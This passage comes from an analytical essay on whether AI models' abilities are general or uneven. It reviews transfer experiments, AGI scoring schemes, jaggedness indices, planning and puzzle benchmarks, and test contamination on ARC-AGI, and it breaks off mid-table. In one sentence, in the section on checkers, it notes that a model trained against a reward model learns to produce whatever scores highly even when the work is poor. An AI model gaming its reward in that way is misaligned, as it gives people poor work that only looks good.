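There is also some doubt about how much reinforcement learning adds. In the experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the untrained Qwen solved 73% of 500 mathematics problems with one attempt at each, and the trained version solved 87%. With 1,024 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 97.8% and the trained one 96.6%. On these problems, training mostly made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt. But on puzzles that involve moving coloured boxes around a grid, which the untrained model hardly ever solved in a single attempt,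 training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Training can apparently extend what a model can do, at least where the model starts out weak.

These experiments give each side some support. Training on logic puzzles helped with mathematics, so the skills are not entirely separate. But they are not fully general either, because a model that was already good at mathematics still needed thousands of examples to learn to solve knights-and-knaves puzzles. The models were small, and most of them trained on one field at a time, so a leading model that has trained on hundreds of fields may transfer better. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a hint of this when a model trained on all six fields together generally did as well in each as a model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better.

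### Checkable answers

Current models are best at mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. Both accounts of their breadth predict this. If models are general learners, they should improve fastest where feedback is quick and reliable, as people do. If they are collections of narrow skills, they should be best where developers can train them most easily, and a good checker makes training easier. A model's proof of a famous theorem therefore does little to show which account is right.

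A better test would use a field that has competent human judges but no automatic checker, and for which nobody has bought training data. Researchers could measure how well successive models do in that field as developers train them on other things. If the models' ability is general, they should improve there too, but if it is trained in field by field, they should stay about where they were until somebody buys the data. A general learner should also need fewer examples for its hundredth field than for its tenth. Developers probably have the records to check this, but they have good commercial reasons to keep them private.

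The closest thing to such a test is Yin and colleagues' comparison of training on mathematics with training on open-ended conversation. Before training, a judge preferred their model's replies to those of a reference model 4.3% of the time. Training on mathematics, with a checker, raised this to 29.9%. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored about the same, at 30.3%. Training Yin and colleagues' model on open-ended requests, with a reward model to score the replies, raised its win rate to 61.2%.

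So training on problems with checkable answers improved conversation a good deal and then stopped helping. Transfer in the other direction had hardly any limit, as training on conversation raised the programming score from 58.5% to 82.3%, about as much as training on mathematics did. A language model judged the conversations, so the scores partly reflect the kinds of answers language models rate highly. On a second conversation benchmark, though, a large gap remained even after an adjustment for length and formatting.

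### A general method for making specialists

Someone could accept that skills are trained in field by field and still defend the argument from breadth. If one training method works in every field anyone tries, the method is general even if each skill is narrow. Yang and colleagues taught a model to solve knights-and-knaves puzzles using only the puzzles and a checker, without telling it any rules of logic. Cheng, Hao and colleagues used one learning procedure for all six fields and changed only the problems and how answers were checked. In the 1960s, each field needed a different method as well as different knowledge, so a grammar of English was no use for chess.

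For a forecaster, a general method of making specialists might be enough. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, doubled to cover a year and divided evenly among the 800 occupations Foody mentions, comes to about $1.5 million each, which developers can easily afford. If that bought competence in every occupation, it would hardly matter whether skill at accounting carried over to law. Ng himself expects the piecemeal method, together with models' limited ability to generalise, to keep progress rapid.

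But developers have mostly tried fields where they could get data and score the results. Some work leaves few records, and some can't be scored for years. A company may not know for a decade whether a merger was wise, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored results. Foody, who would like to sell data for every job, writes that professional work also depends on how a particular company does things, which no model has learned in advance.

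Even in programming, the checkers are less reliable than they look. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests and that a good one can fail because of its formatting. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI has stopped using a well-known programming benchmark, and that 59.4% of the 138 tasks checked had substantial faults. Reward models extend training to fields with no right answer, but a model trained this way learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, which may be poor work.

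Developers can get around some of these limits by turning other work into programming. According to the blog post *2025 in Review*, chatbots already write a short program to answer a question whenever they can. That should work well for a budget or a timetable. The post also raises the question of whether a programming notebook would help a model write a better poem, but it's hard to see how a program would test a poem.

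The gap matters most for new work. When a company invents a job, or a change in the law makes the old way of doing one illegal, there are no past examples to buy and nobody has built a checker. People start anyway, make many mistakes in the first month, and learn from complaints.

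## Measuring how even a model's abilities are

If developers add skills to a model one field at a time, the model should be weak in the fields they have neglected. The third of the six questions is whether a model has any large gaps when measured against a full inventory of human abilities.

Morris, Altman and colleagues, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), credit the term "jagged" to Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). In the 2023 study, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group were given work tasks, and some could use OpenAI's GPT-4. On eighteen tasks about developing a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more of the work, took 25% less time and wrote better answers. On another task, consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands deserved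 investment. About 84% of those without GPT-4 got this right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with it.

The researchers picked the brand task because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are. But many experienced consultants trusted the model's answer because they couldn't tell from the task that GPT-4 would do worse on it than on the others.

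To measure how even a model's abilities are, a researcher needs a list of abilities and a way to combine the scores. Psychologists' lists typically have ten to twenty broad abilities, but Morris and colleagues also mention an American list of 232 work activities and a European list of about 14,000 skills. A researcher using a short list can miss a weakness within a broad category, but testing 14,000 skills would take too long.

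### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from psychology. For about a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory summarizes the results as a set of broad abilities, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI out of 100, with ten points for each of ten abilities.

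| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This list meets the third question's main requirement. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, psychologists had settled the list's structure beforehand, so a model can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection of abilities. The paper also notes that breadth here means covering many abilities, not coping with unfamiliar conditions.

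The weights are easier to dispute. Speed has the same weight as reasoning, and GPT-5 lost points for being slow with pictures and with a mouse, which matters little to someone who needs a proof within a few days. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable.

The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there. Full marks in all ten areas is a demanding standard for people too. Hendrycks and colleagues say it means mastering every area, which is more than a college degree requires.

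The rise from 27 to 57 is a poor guide to when a model will reach 100. Ten of the thirty extra points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, and a model can only make that kind of gain once. The score for storing memories hadn't changed at all.

That zero is the largest gap in the table. Developers fix a model's weights when training ends, so the model can use what is in its current conversation but learns nothing lasting from it. The tests for this ability include summarising the ending of a novel draft the model was shown the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

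A harness can hide much of a model's lack of long-term memory by saving notes and putting them into the next prompt, or by feeding the model a whole archive at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they break down on work that builds up over weeks. Notes are still useful. An employee with no long-term memory and a very good notebook could do many jobs, but would not get better at them with practice.

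In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd says he thinks today's AI is superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. Some people argue that current models would already count as AGI with the right harness. Todd replies that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that if nobody has built that harness yet, then AGI doesn't exist yet.

The other gaps looked more tractable. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott went through them one by one in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, while people averaged 88.9%. On a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture, so the problem was probably perception rather than reasoning. The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether the events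 in a video were physically possible.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to deal with all of these and thought only long-term memory needed a breakthrough, about as big as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

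A total of 57% lets a model make up for having no long-term memory by being good at algebra. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence needs adequate ability in every area, and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called the generalised mean. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + ... + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

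Fourati's coherence measure is the average value of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1:

coherence = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

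So the same ten scores put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, depending on the rule.

Most of that drop comes from GPT-5's score of 0% on storing memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with about a millionth of full marks. If GPT-5 had scored 1% instead, its ordinary average would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its coherence would have jumped from 24% to about 36%. With a memory score of 30%, its coherence would have reached about 55%. Because the measure is so sensitive to whether a score is zero or just above it, it isn't much use for judging how far away AGI is.

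A strict average also falls whenever somebody divides an ability more finely and finds another zero, and everyone has some zeros on a fine enough list. GPT-5 got seven points out of ten for reasoning. One of the three it lost was for "adaptation", which means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the parts of the reasoning score, that one missing point lowers the score from 70% to 19%.

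Fourati defends the lower figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support because two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

Which rule is better depends on the work. If a job needs all ten abilities at once, the weakest one sets the limit and the ordinary average is badly misleading. If the model can avoid its weak spot, say by looking things up, the ordinary average is nearer the truth. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory would be severely limited, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Knowing that a model has no long-term memory and poor vision is more useful to a forecaster than either score, 57% or 24%.

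### Jaggedness against a human baseline

Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so evidence for newer models is more scattered. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that Huang had not given a definition or test, and collected Astra's results. They included 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating business tasks. Nobody had tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence.

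That extremely jagged pattern may be misleading, because percentages on different tests aren't comparable unless we know how people do on each. A score of 41% on one test may be more impressive than 98% on another.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, deal with this by measuring each score against people's scores. They take the model's score on a task, x, subtract the human average, μ, and divide by the human standard deviation, σ, which is a measure of how much people differ from one another:

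z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 2 means the model is two standard deviations better than the average person. They cut off any z above 3 or below −3, so that one absurdly high score can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores over N tasks:

J = √(sum of (z − average z)² / N)

The two tasks in their worked example are the 2025 AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

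| | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20, so z = 1.99 | 14.25, so z = 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41%, so z = −1.02 | 75%, so z = 0.47 |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores are each about 1.50 from their average, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's are each 0.91 from theirs, so its index is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks and improved more on the one where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker, so its abilities were more even.

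The index measures only how even a model's abilities are. A model exactly two standard deviations worse than people at everything would have an index of 0, and so would a model exactly two standard deviations better, so readers also need the average z to judge how able a model is.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks can't support a conclusion about how jagged a model is. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the model's scores. If we add a third task, such as storing long-term memories, and both models get the lowest possible z of −3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index becomes 2.05 and Gemini 3 Pro's becomes 2.19. The newer model is now the more jagged one, because it improved on the first two tasks but not on the third. Whether the index shows models getting smoother therefore depends heavily on whether it includes tasks on which they have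 not improved.

The mathematics score is also capped at a z of 2.50, the score for a perfect paper, so the exam cannot distinguish a model that gets every question right from one that can also do original research. The people who sat the mathematics exam were also a much more select group than those who tried the puzzles. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would look stronger at mathematics and probably more uneven.

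### Whether abilities rise together

Gaps in a model's abilities are less worrying if abilities tend to rise together, because general progress will then fill them in. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found the same pattern in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. A single common factor accounted for much of the variation, and larger models generally scored higher on it.

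Differences in model size alone could make scores in different subjects correlate, so a high correlation doesn't establish general intelligence. Suppose a model's law score is its size plus a contribution from legal training, its medicine score is its size plus a contribution from medical training, and size and the two contributions are unrelated. If size has a variance of 9 across the models and each contribution has a variance of 1, the correlation between law and medicine scores is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models of the same size, it is zero. Similarly, spelling and running speed correlate in a primary school because older children are better at both.

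Piecemeal training would have a similar effect, since a company that can afford a bigger model can usually also afford data in more fields. Twelve written tests will also make a model's abilities look more unified than a set of tests that includes hearing and memory. Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If all 591 models score zero on storing memories, that score doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with any other score and drops out of the analysis.

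The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method gives each model a single ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It then finds the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because ability and difficulty are on the same scale, researchers can compare models that have never taken the same test. GPT-4 has an index of 126, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 153, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

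The index is good evidence that models have improved a great deal, but much weaker evidence that they have a single general ability, because its formula assumes that they do. A model that is very weak in one area still gets one number, and the weakness shows up only as benchmark scores that fit the formula badly. Burnham (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for patterns beyond the general one. The next strongest pattern separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, as Claude models then tended to be, from models with the opposite profile.

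Task lengths give a more direct comparison between fields. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the best models could handle tasks of roughly one to several hours in software, contest mathematics and science questions, and that this length was doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, they could manage only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter, but the length was growing at about the same rate. For Tesla's driving software, it was doubling only about every twenty months.

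A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind software in the middle of 2025. The gap does seem to be closing roughly as this estimate implies, since AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a recent test of computer use. A forecaster can estimate how long a gap like this will last. Storing long-term memories is different, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero and there was no upward trend to extend.

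### Judging research proposals

A more recently found weakness is close to the models' greatest strengths. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang ran the test again on three newer models and reported the results in a post, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Astra was one of the strongest models on sale. The other two models scored near chance.

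With only 92 pairs, a score typically varies by about five percentage points either way by chance. The newer models may therefore be no worse than the older one, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean that a model tends to prefer bad proposals. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 60% and 77%, and there is no sign that the gap is closing. The labels are opinions, and people evidently disagree with them nearly a quarter of the time. Some of the experts' knowledge may just be of what is fashionable in their field.

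This test is close to the kind that would help decide whether models' breadth is general, because competent people can judge the skill but no automatic checker exists for it. Newer models had improved at other things but not at this, as we would expect if developers train skills one field at a time. One small test can't settle the question, but it counts against the idea that general progress fixes every weakness, especially since the models that failed it are excellent at mathematics and code.

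### Whether people are jagged too

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and one other colleague, argues that human intelligence isn't general either. People are good at the things that helped their ancestors survive, and they overlook the tasks they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and a computer program can play far better. If that is right, calling a model jagged may only mean that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours.

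Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits, people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are probably right about the space of all possible problems, but Simon and Minsky predicted machines that could do the work people do. The right standard for that prediction is the human profile of abilities, however odd it may look from outside. A machine that can't remember last week's meeting falls short of that standard, even though people have limits of their own, such as being unable to echolocate. Morris and colleagues build this standard into their index by counting a model as smooth if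 its strengths and weaknesses match those of people in general.

Human unevenness matters when a model is compared with one person. A fine surgeon may be hopeless at algebra, but nobody concludes that surgeons lack general intelligence. It would be unfair to demand that a model have no weak spots, or to count every small gap on a list of 14,000 skills. The gaps that matter are in skills that nearly all competent adults have.

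Goldfeder and colleagues would rather judge an intelligence by how quickly it learns new tasks than by how many it can already do. By that standard, the score of zero for long-term memory looks more serious than the other gaps, because people fill their own gaps by storing what they learn. A surgeon who needs algebra can take an evening class and still know it the following year. A model with fixed weights can keep notes, but the skill itself doesn't lastingly improve until developers train the model again.

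## Today's models on blocks, puzzles and altered problems

The fourth question is whether a system still does well when someone enlarges the task, rewords it or replaces it with a new one. Most early programs did not, and for several years language models did not either, even on the toy domains of the 1960s.

### The same blocks under other names

The usual test was PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues built in 2022 and 2023. Its blocks problems are small, with at most five blocks and best solutions of at most 16 steps (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025). GPT-4 still failed most of them, and it did even worse on a disguised version whose objects and actions have names unrelated to blocks. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all the plain problems but only about half of the disguised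 ones.

A made-up example shows how the disguise works.

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Red is on blue. Blue and yellow are on the table. Nothing is on red or yellow. The hand is empty. | vop(k3, m8). tez(m8), tez(r1). lun(k3), lun(r1). gaf. |
| Goal | Blue is on yellow. | vop(m8, r1) |
| One of the rules | If x is on y, nothing is on x and the hand is empty, you may lift x off y. Then the hand holds x and nothing is on y. | If vop(x, y), lun(x) and gaf, you may sib(x, y). Then pim(x) and lun(y). |
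| Solution | Lift red off blue, put red on the table, pick up blue, put blue on yellow. | sib(k3, m8), dor(k3), wek(m8), hux(m8, r1) |

The disguised version of the problem differs from the plain one only in its names. A classical planner, a search program descended from those of the 1960s, does equally well on both because it uses only the stated rules. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about blocks and tables. If it does worse on the disguised version, then some of its success on the plain one came from associations with the words or from similar problems in its training data. The disguise applies McDermott's "G0034" test to the problem instead of the program.

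A gap doesn't prove that a model can't reason, though. Most people would find the disguised version much harder too, and would probably cope by working out that "vop" means "on".

In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with a classical planner and concluded that the models still needed such a planner's help to give consistent results. Corrêa and colleagues then ran a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including lifts, planetary rovers and a warehouse game called Sokoban. Some blocks problems had hundreds of blocks, and the largest had 477, which can be arranged in more than 10^1,000 ways. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

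| Problems solved, out of 360 | Plain | Disguised | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

So the models that solved more problems also depended less on the wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost hardly anything.

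Its training may have helped somewhat. The model's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the blocks world, Sokoban and two other domains under the disguise from their structure alone, but never the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in those it didn't, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

On the blocks problems, Gemini often followed the old rule of putting every block on the table before building the towers. The rule was probably in its training text, but no programmer had to choose it for this task.

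Classical planners still have advantages. They often finish in seconds on a single processor, whereas the models need racks of expensive chips. They are also better at finding the shortest plan. On the rover problems, the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 and Gemini solved 16.

### SHRDLU's dialogue with new machinery

For *SHRDLU*, an online reconstruction of Winograd's famous blocks program, Hesse (2025) gave OpenAI's models the requests from Winograd's published dialogue and three actions: moving the hand, grasping and letting go. The models received the position of every object as text, so, like the original program, they had a complete description of the table.

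GPT-5 Pro scored 38 out of 41 points, GPT-5.1 scored 32, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 13, as did a modern translation of SHRDLU's surviving code. A recording of the original demonstration scored 40, but it only replays a script. The translation's score may be unfair to Winograd, since the translation seems to come from a different version of the program and the surviving code reproduces only part of the demonstration.

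This is a small experiment. Hesse ran each system once and describes the scoring as a bit ad hoc. The dialogue has been famous for fifty years, so it must have been in GPT-5 Pro's training data. The run took GPT-5 Pro almost five and a half hours and cost $95. Requests averaged about eight minutes, as long as Bernstein's 1957 chess program took to make a move.

Still, Winograd had to write a grammar, a dictionary and procedures for moving blocks, whereas Hesse only gave a general model a description of the table and the three actions. The model handled nearly the whole dialogue.

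### Puzzles that grow

The old programs' characteristic weakness was that they could do well on a puzzle of one size and fail on a larger one. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported the same weakness in reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer.

Apple's researchers used four puzzles. GPS had solved versions of two of them, the Tower of Hanoi (where no disc may sit on a smaller one) and the river crossing. In Apple's version of the river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two were the blocks world and checker jumping, in which red and blue counters in a row swap sides.

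The Tower of Hanoi grows fastest. To move the largest of n discs, the player must first move the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, and afterwards must move them back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2^n − 1. The last column below assumes a model uses about ten tokens to write each move.

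| Discs | Moves | Tokens to write them out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about 300 |
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, but with about eight or more discs, nearly all its solutions were wrong. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini collapsed in the same way. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less working, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

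More oddly, Claude usually failed the river crossing puzzle with only three pairs of people. That version takes 11 moves, and Claude made its first mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger crossings. If so, the models' success depended on how familiar a puzzle was as well as how hard it was.

A failure in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows what going wrong looks like. Qwen3-4B, a small model, got the first 22 moves of a seven-disc puzzle right. It then put disc 5 on top of disc 3, which is illegal, carried on for another forty moves and announced at move 63 that it had finished. Seven discs take 127 moves. (Six take 63.)

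Critics raised two good objections to the Apple paper. The first was that some of the puzzles were impossible. Nobody can complete the river crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the paper's original version marked models down for failing to do the impossible. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, and replied that the models mostly failed at three pairs anyway.

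Second, the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the solution for fifteen discs is about five times too long to fit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a short program that prints the fifteen-disc solution, and they nearly always got it right. It also argued that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than twelve discs from their test. But they pointed out that with eight discs the models went wrong at around move 40, long before they reached the token limit, and that a program for this puzzle is easy to memorise.

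Another possible defence is that the models made occasional slips, which add up over a long solution, but this doesn't fit the numbers very well. Suppose a model solves the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 95% of the time. If it is equally likely to slip at every move, it should solve the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 66% of the time (0.95^(255/31)). Claude did far worse. It also made its first mistake earlier with twelve discs than with ten, whereas a steady rate of slips would put the first mistake at about the same move in both. The models seem to have done worse on the larger puzzles from the beginning.

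Shojaee and colleagues were right that the models of early 2025 broke down as puzzles grew, but they were too quick to suggest that this might be a fundamental barrier. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5, released two months after the Apple paper, could write a correct 1,729-step plan for a lift problem in one attempt and without tools. That plan is longer than the solution for ten discs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of their 45 blocks problems, but Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, while the Apple version required the fewest moves.

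### An irrelevant remark about kiwis

Models can also fail problems that a ten-year-old could do when the wording changes. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses another Apple study, which added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a model that subtracts the five smaller kiwis gets 185.

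Every model in the study did substantially worse with such details. Mitchell takes this as a sign that models can be brittle, and quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The kiwi question distinguishes between two ways of getting a school problem right. A pupil who pictures the kiwis has no reason to subtract anything, while one who has learned that the numbers in a problem are there to be used, and that "but" often signals subtraction, will subtract five. The mistake shows that a high score on the original problems overstated what the models had learned. It doesn't show that a model is wholly unlike a person, because plenty of children make the same mistake.

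The study tested models that are now old, so its result shouldn't be quoted as describing current ones. The kiwi problem is also no longer a good test, because it has appeared in so many articles that a model may have memorized the answer. A fair test would need new distracting details. The results on disguised planning problems suggest that the strongest models would lose much less accuracy than the old ones did, but this is only a guess, because planning problems contain no useless details.

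### Contamination, and why secrecy isn't enough

The kiwi problem's fame is an example of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. If it had been solving them all by general skill, the publication date should have made little difference.

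To prevent a model from memorising test questions, researchers can use ones written after its training ended, or generate new ones with a program, as Corrêa and colleagues did. They can also keep the questions secret, but a developer could still train the model on thousands of similar ones.

The best evidence that this happens comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests by the researcher François Chollet and, later, the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to add one cell to each shape to make it a square. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but takes people about ten times as long.

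Although every puzzle is different and the official scores use secret ones, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that training had come to cover both tests. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful solutions, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation found a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI also said it had trained an early version of its o3 model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

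The 2026 ARC Prize results also show how well a specialized system can do. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24% a year earlier. One entrant trained a network with only 76 million weights from scratch and scored nearly 36% on the public leaderboard. A network that small has almost no general knowledge, so a system can score fairly well on these puzzles without it.

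### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to be harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and gets no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public. The secret games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help less.

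The score depends on how efficiently a player learns. For each completed level it is roughly

score = (actions a good human player needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The squaring penalizes blind trial and error, which had worked fairly well on an early preview of the games. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) used a search program that learned nothing and only kept track of where it had been. It typically solved 30 of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time.

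The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore much better than an ordinary person's.

In March 2026 no leading model reached 1% on the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the best classical planner on Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems, scored 0.4%. Those problems came with a complete list of objects, actions and rules, as SHRDLU's table did. The games are still toy domains, since everything relevant fits on a small grid, but the model had to work out the objects, actions and rules for itself.

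ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of two models failing that spring. The models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. One game is a very good example of Dreyfus's first step fallacy. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, but it never found the real rule, which the second level required.

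Six months later the models were nearly perfect, in one kind of setup.

| | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
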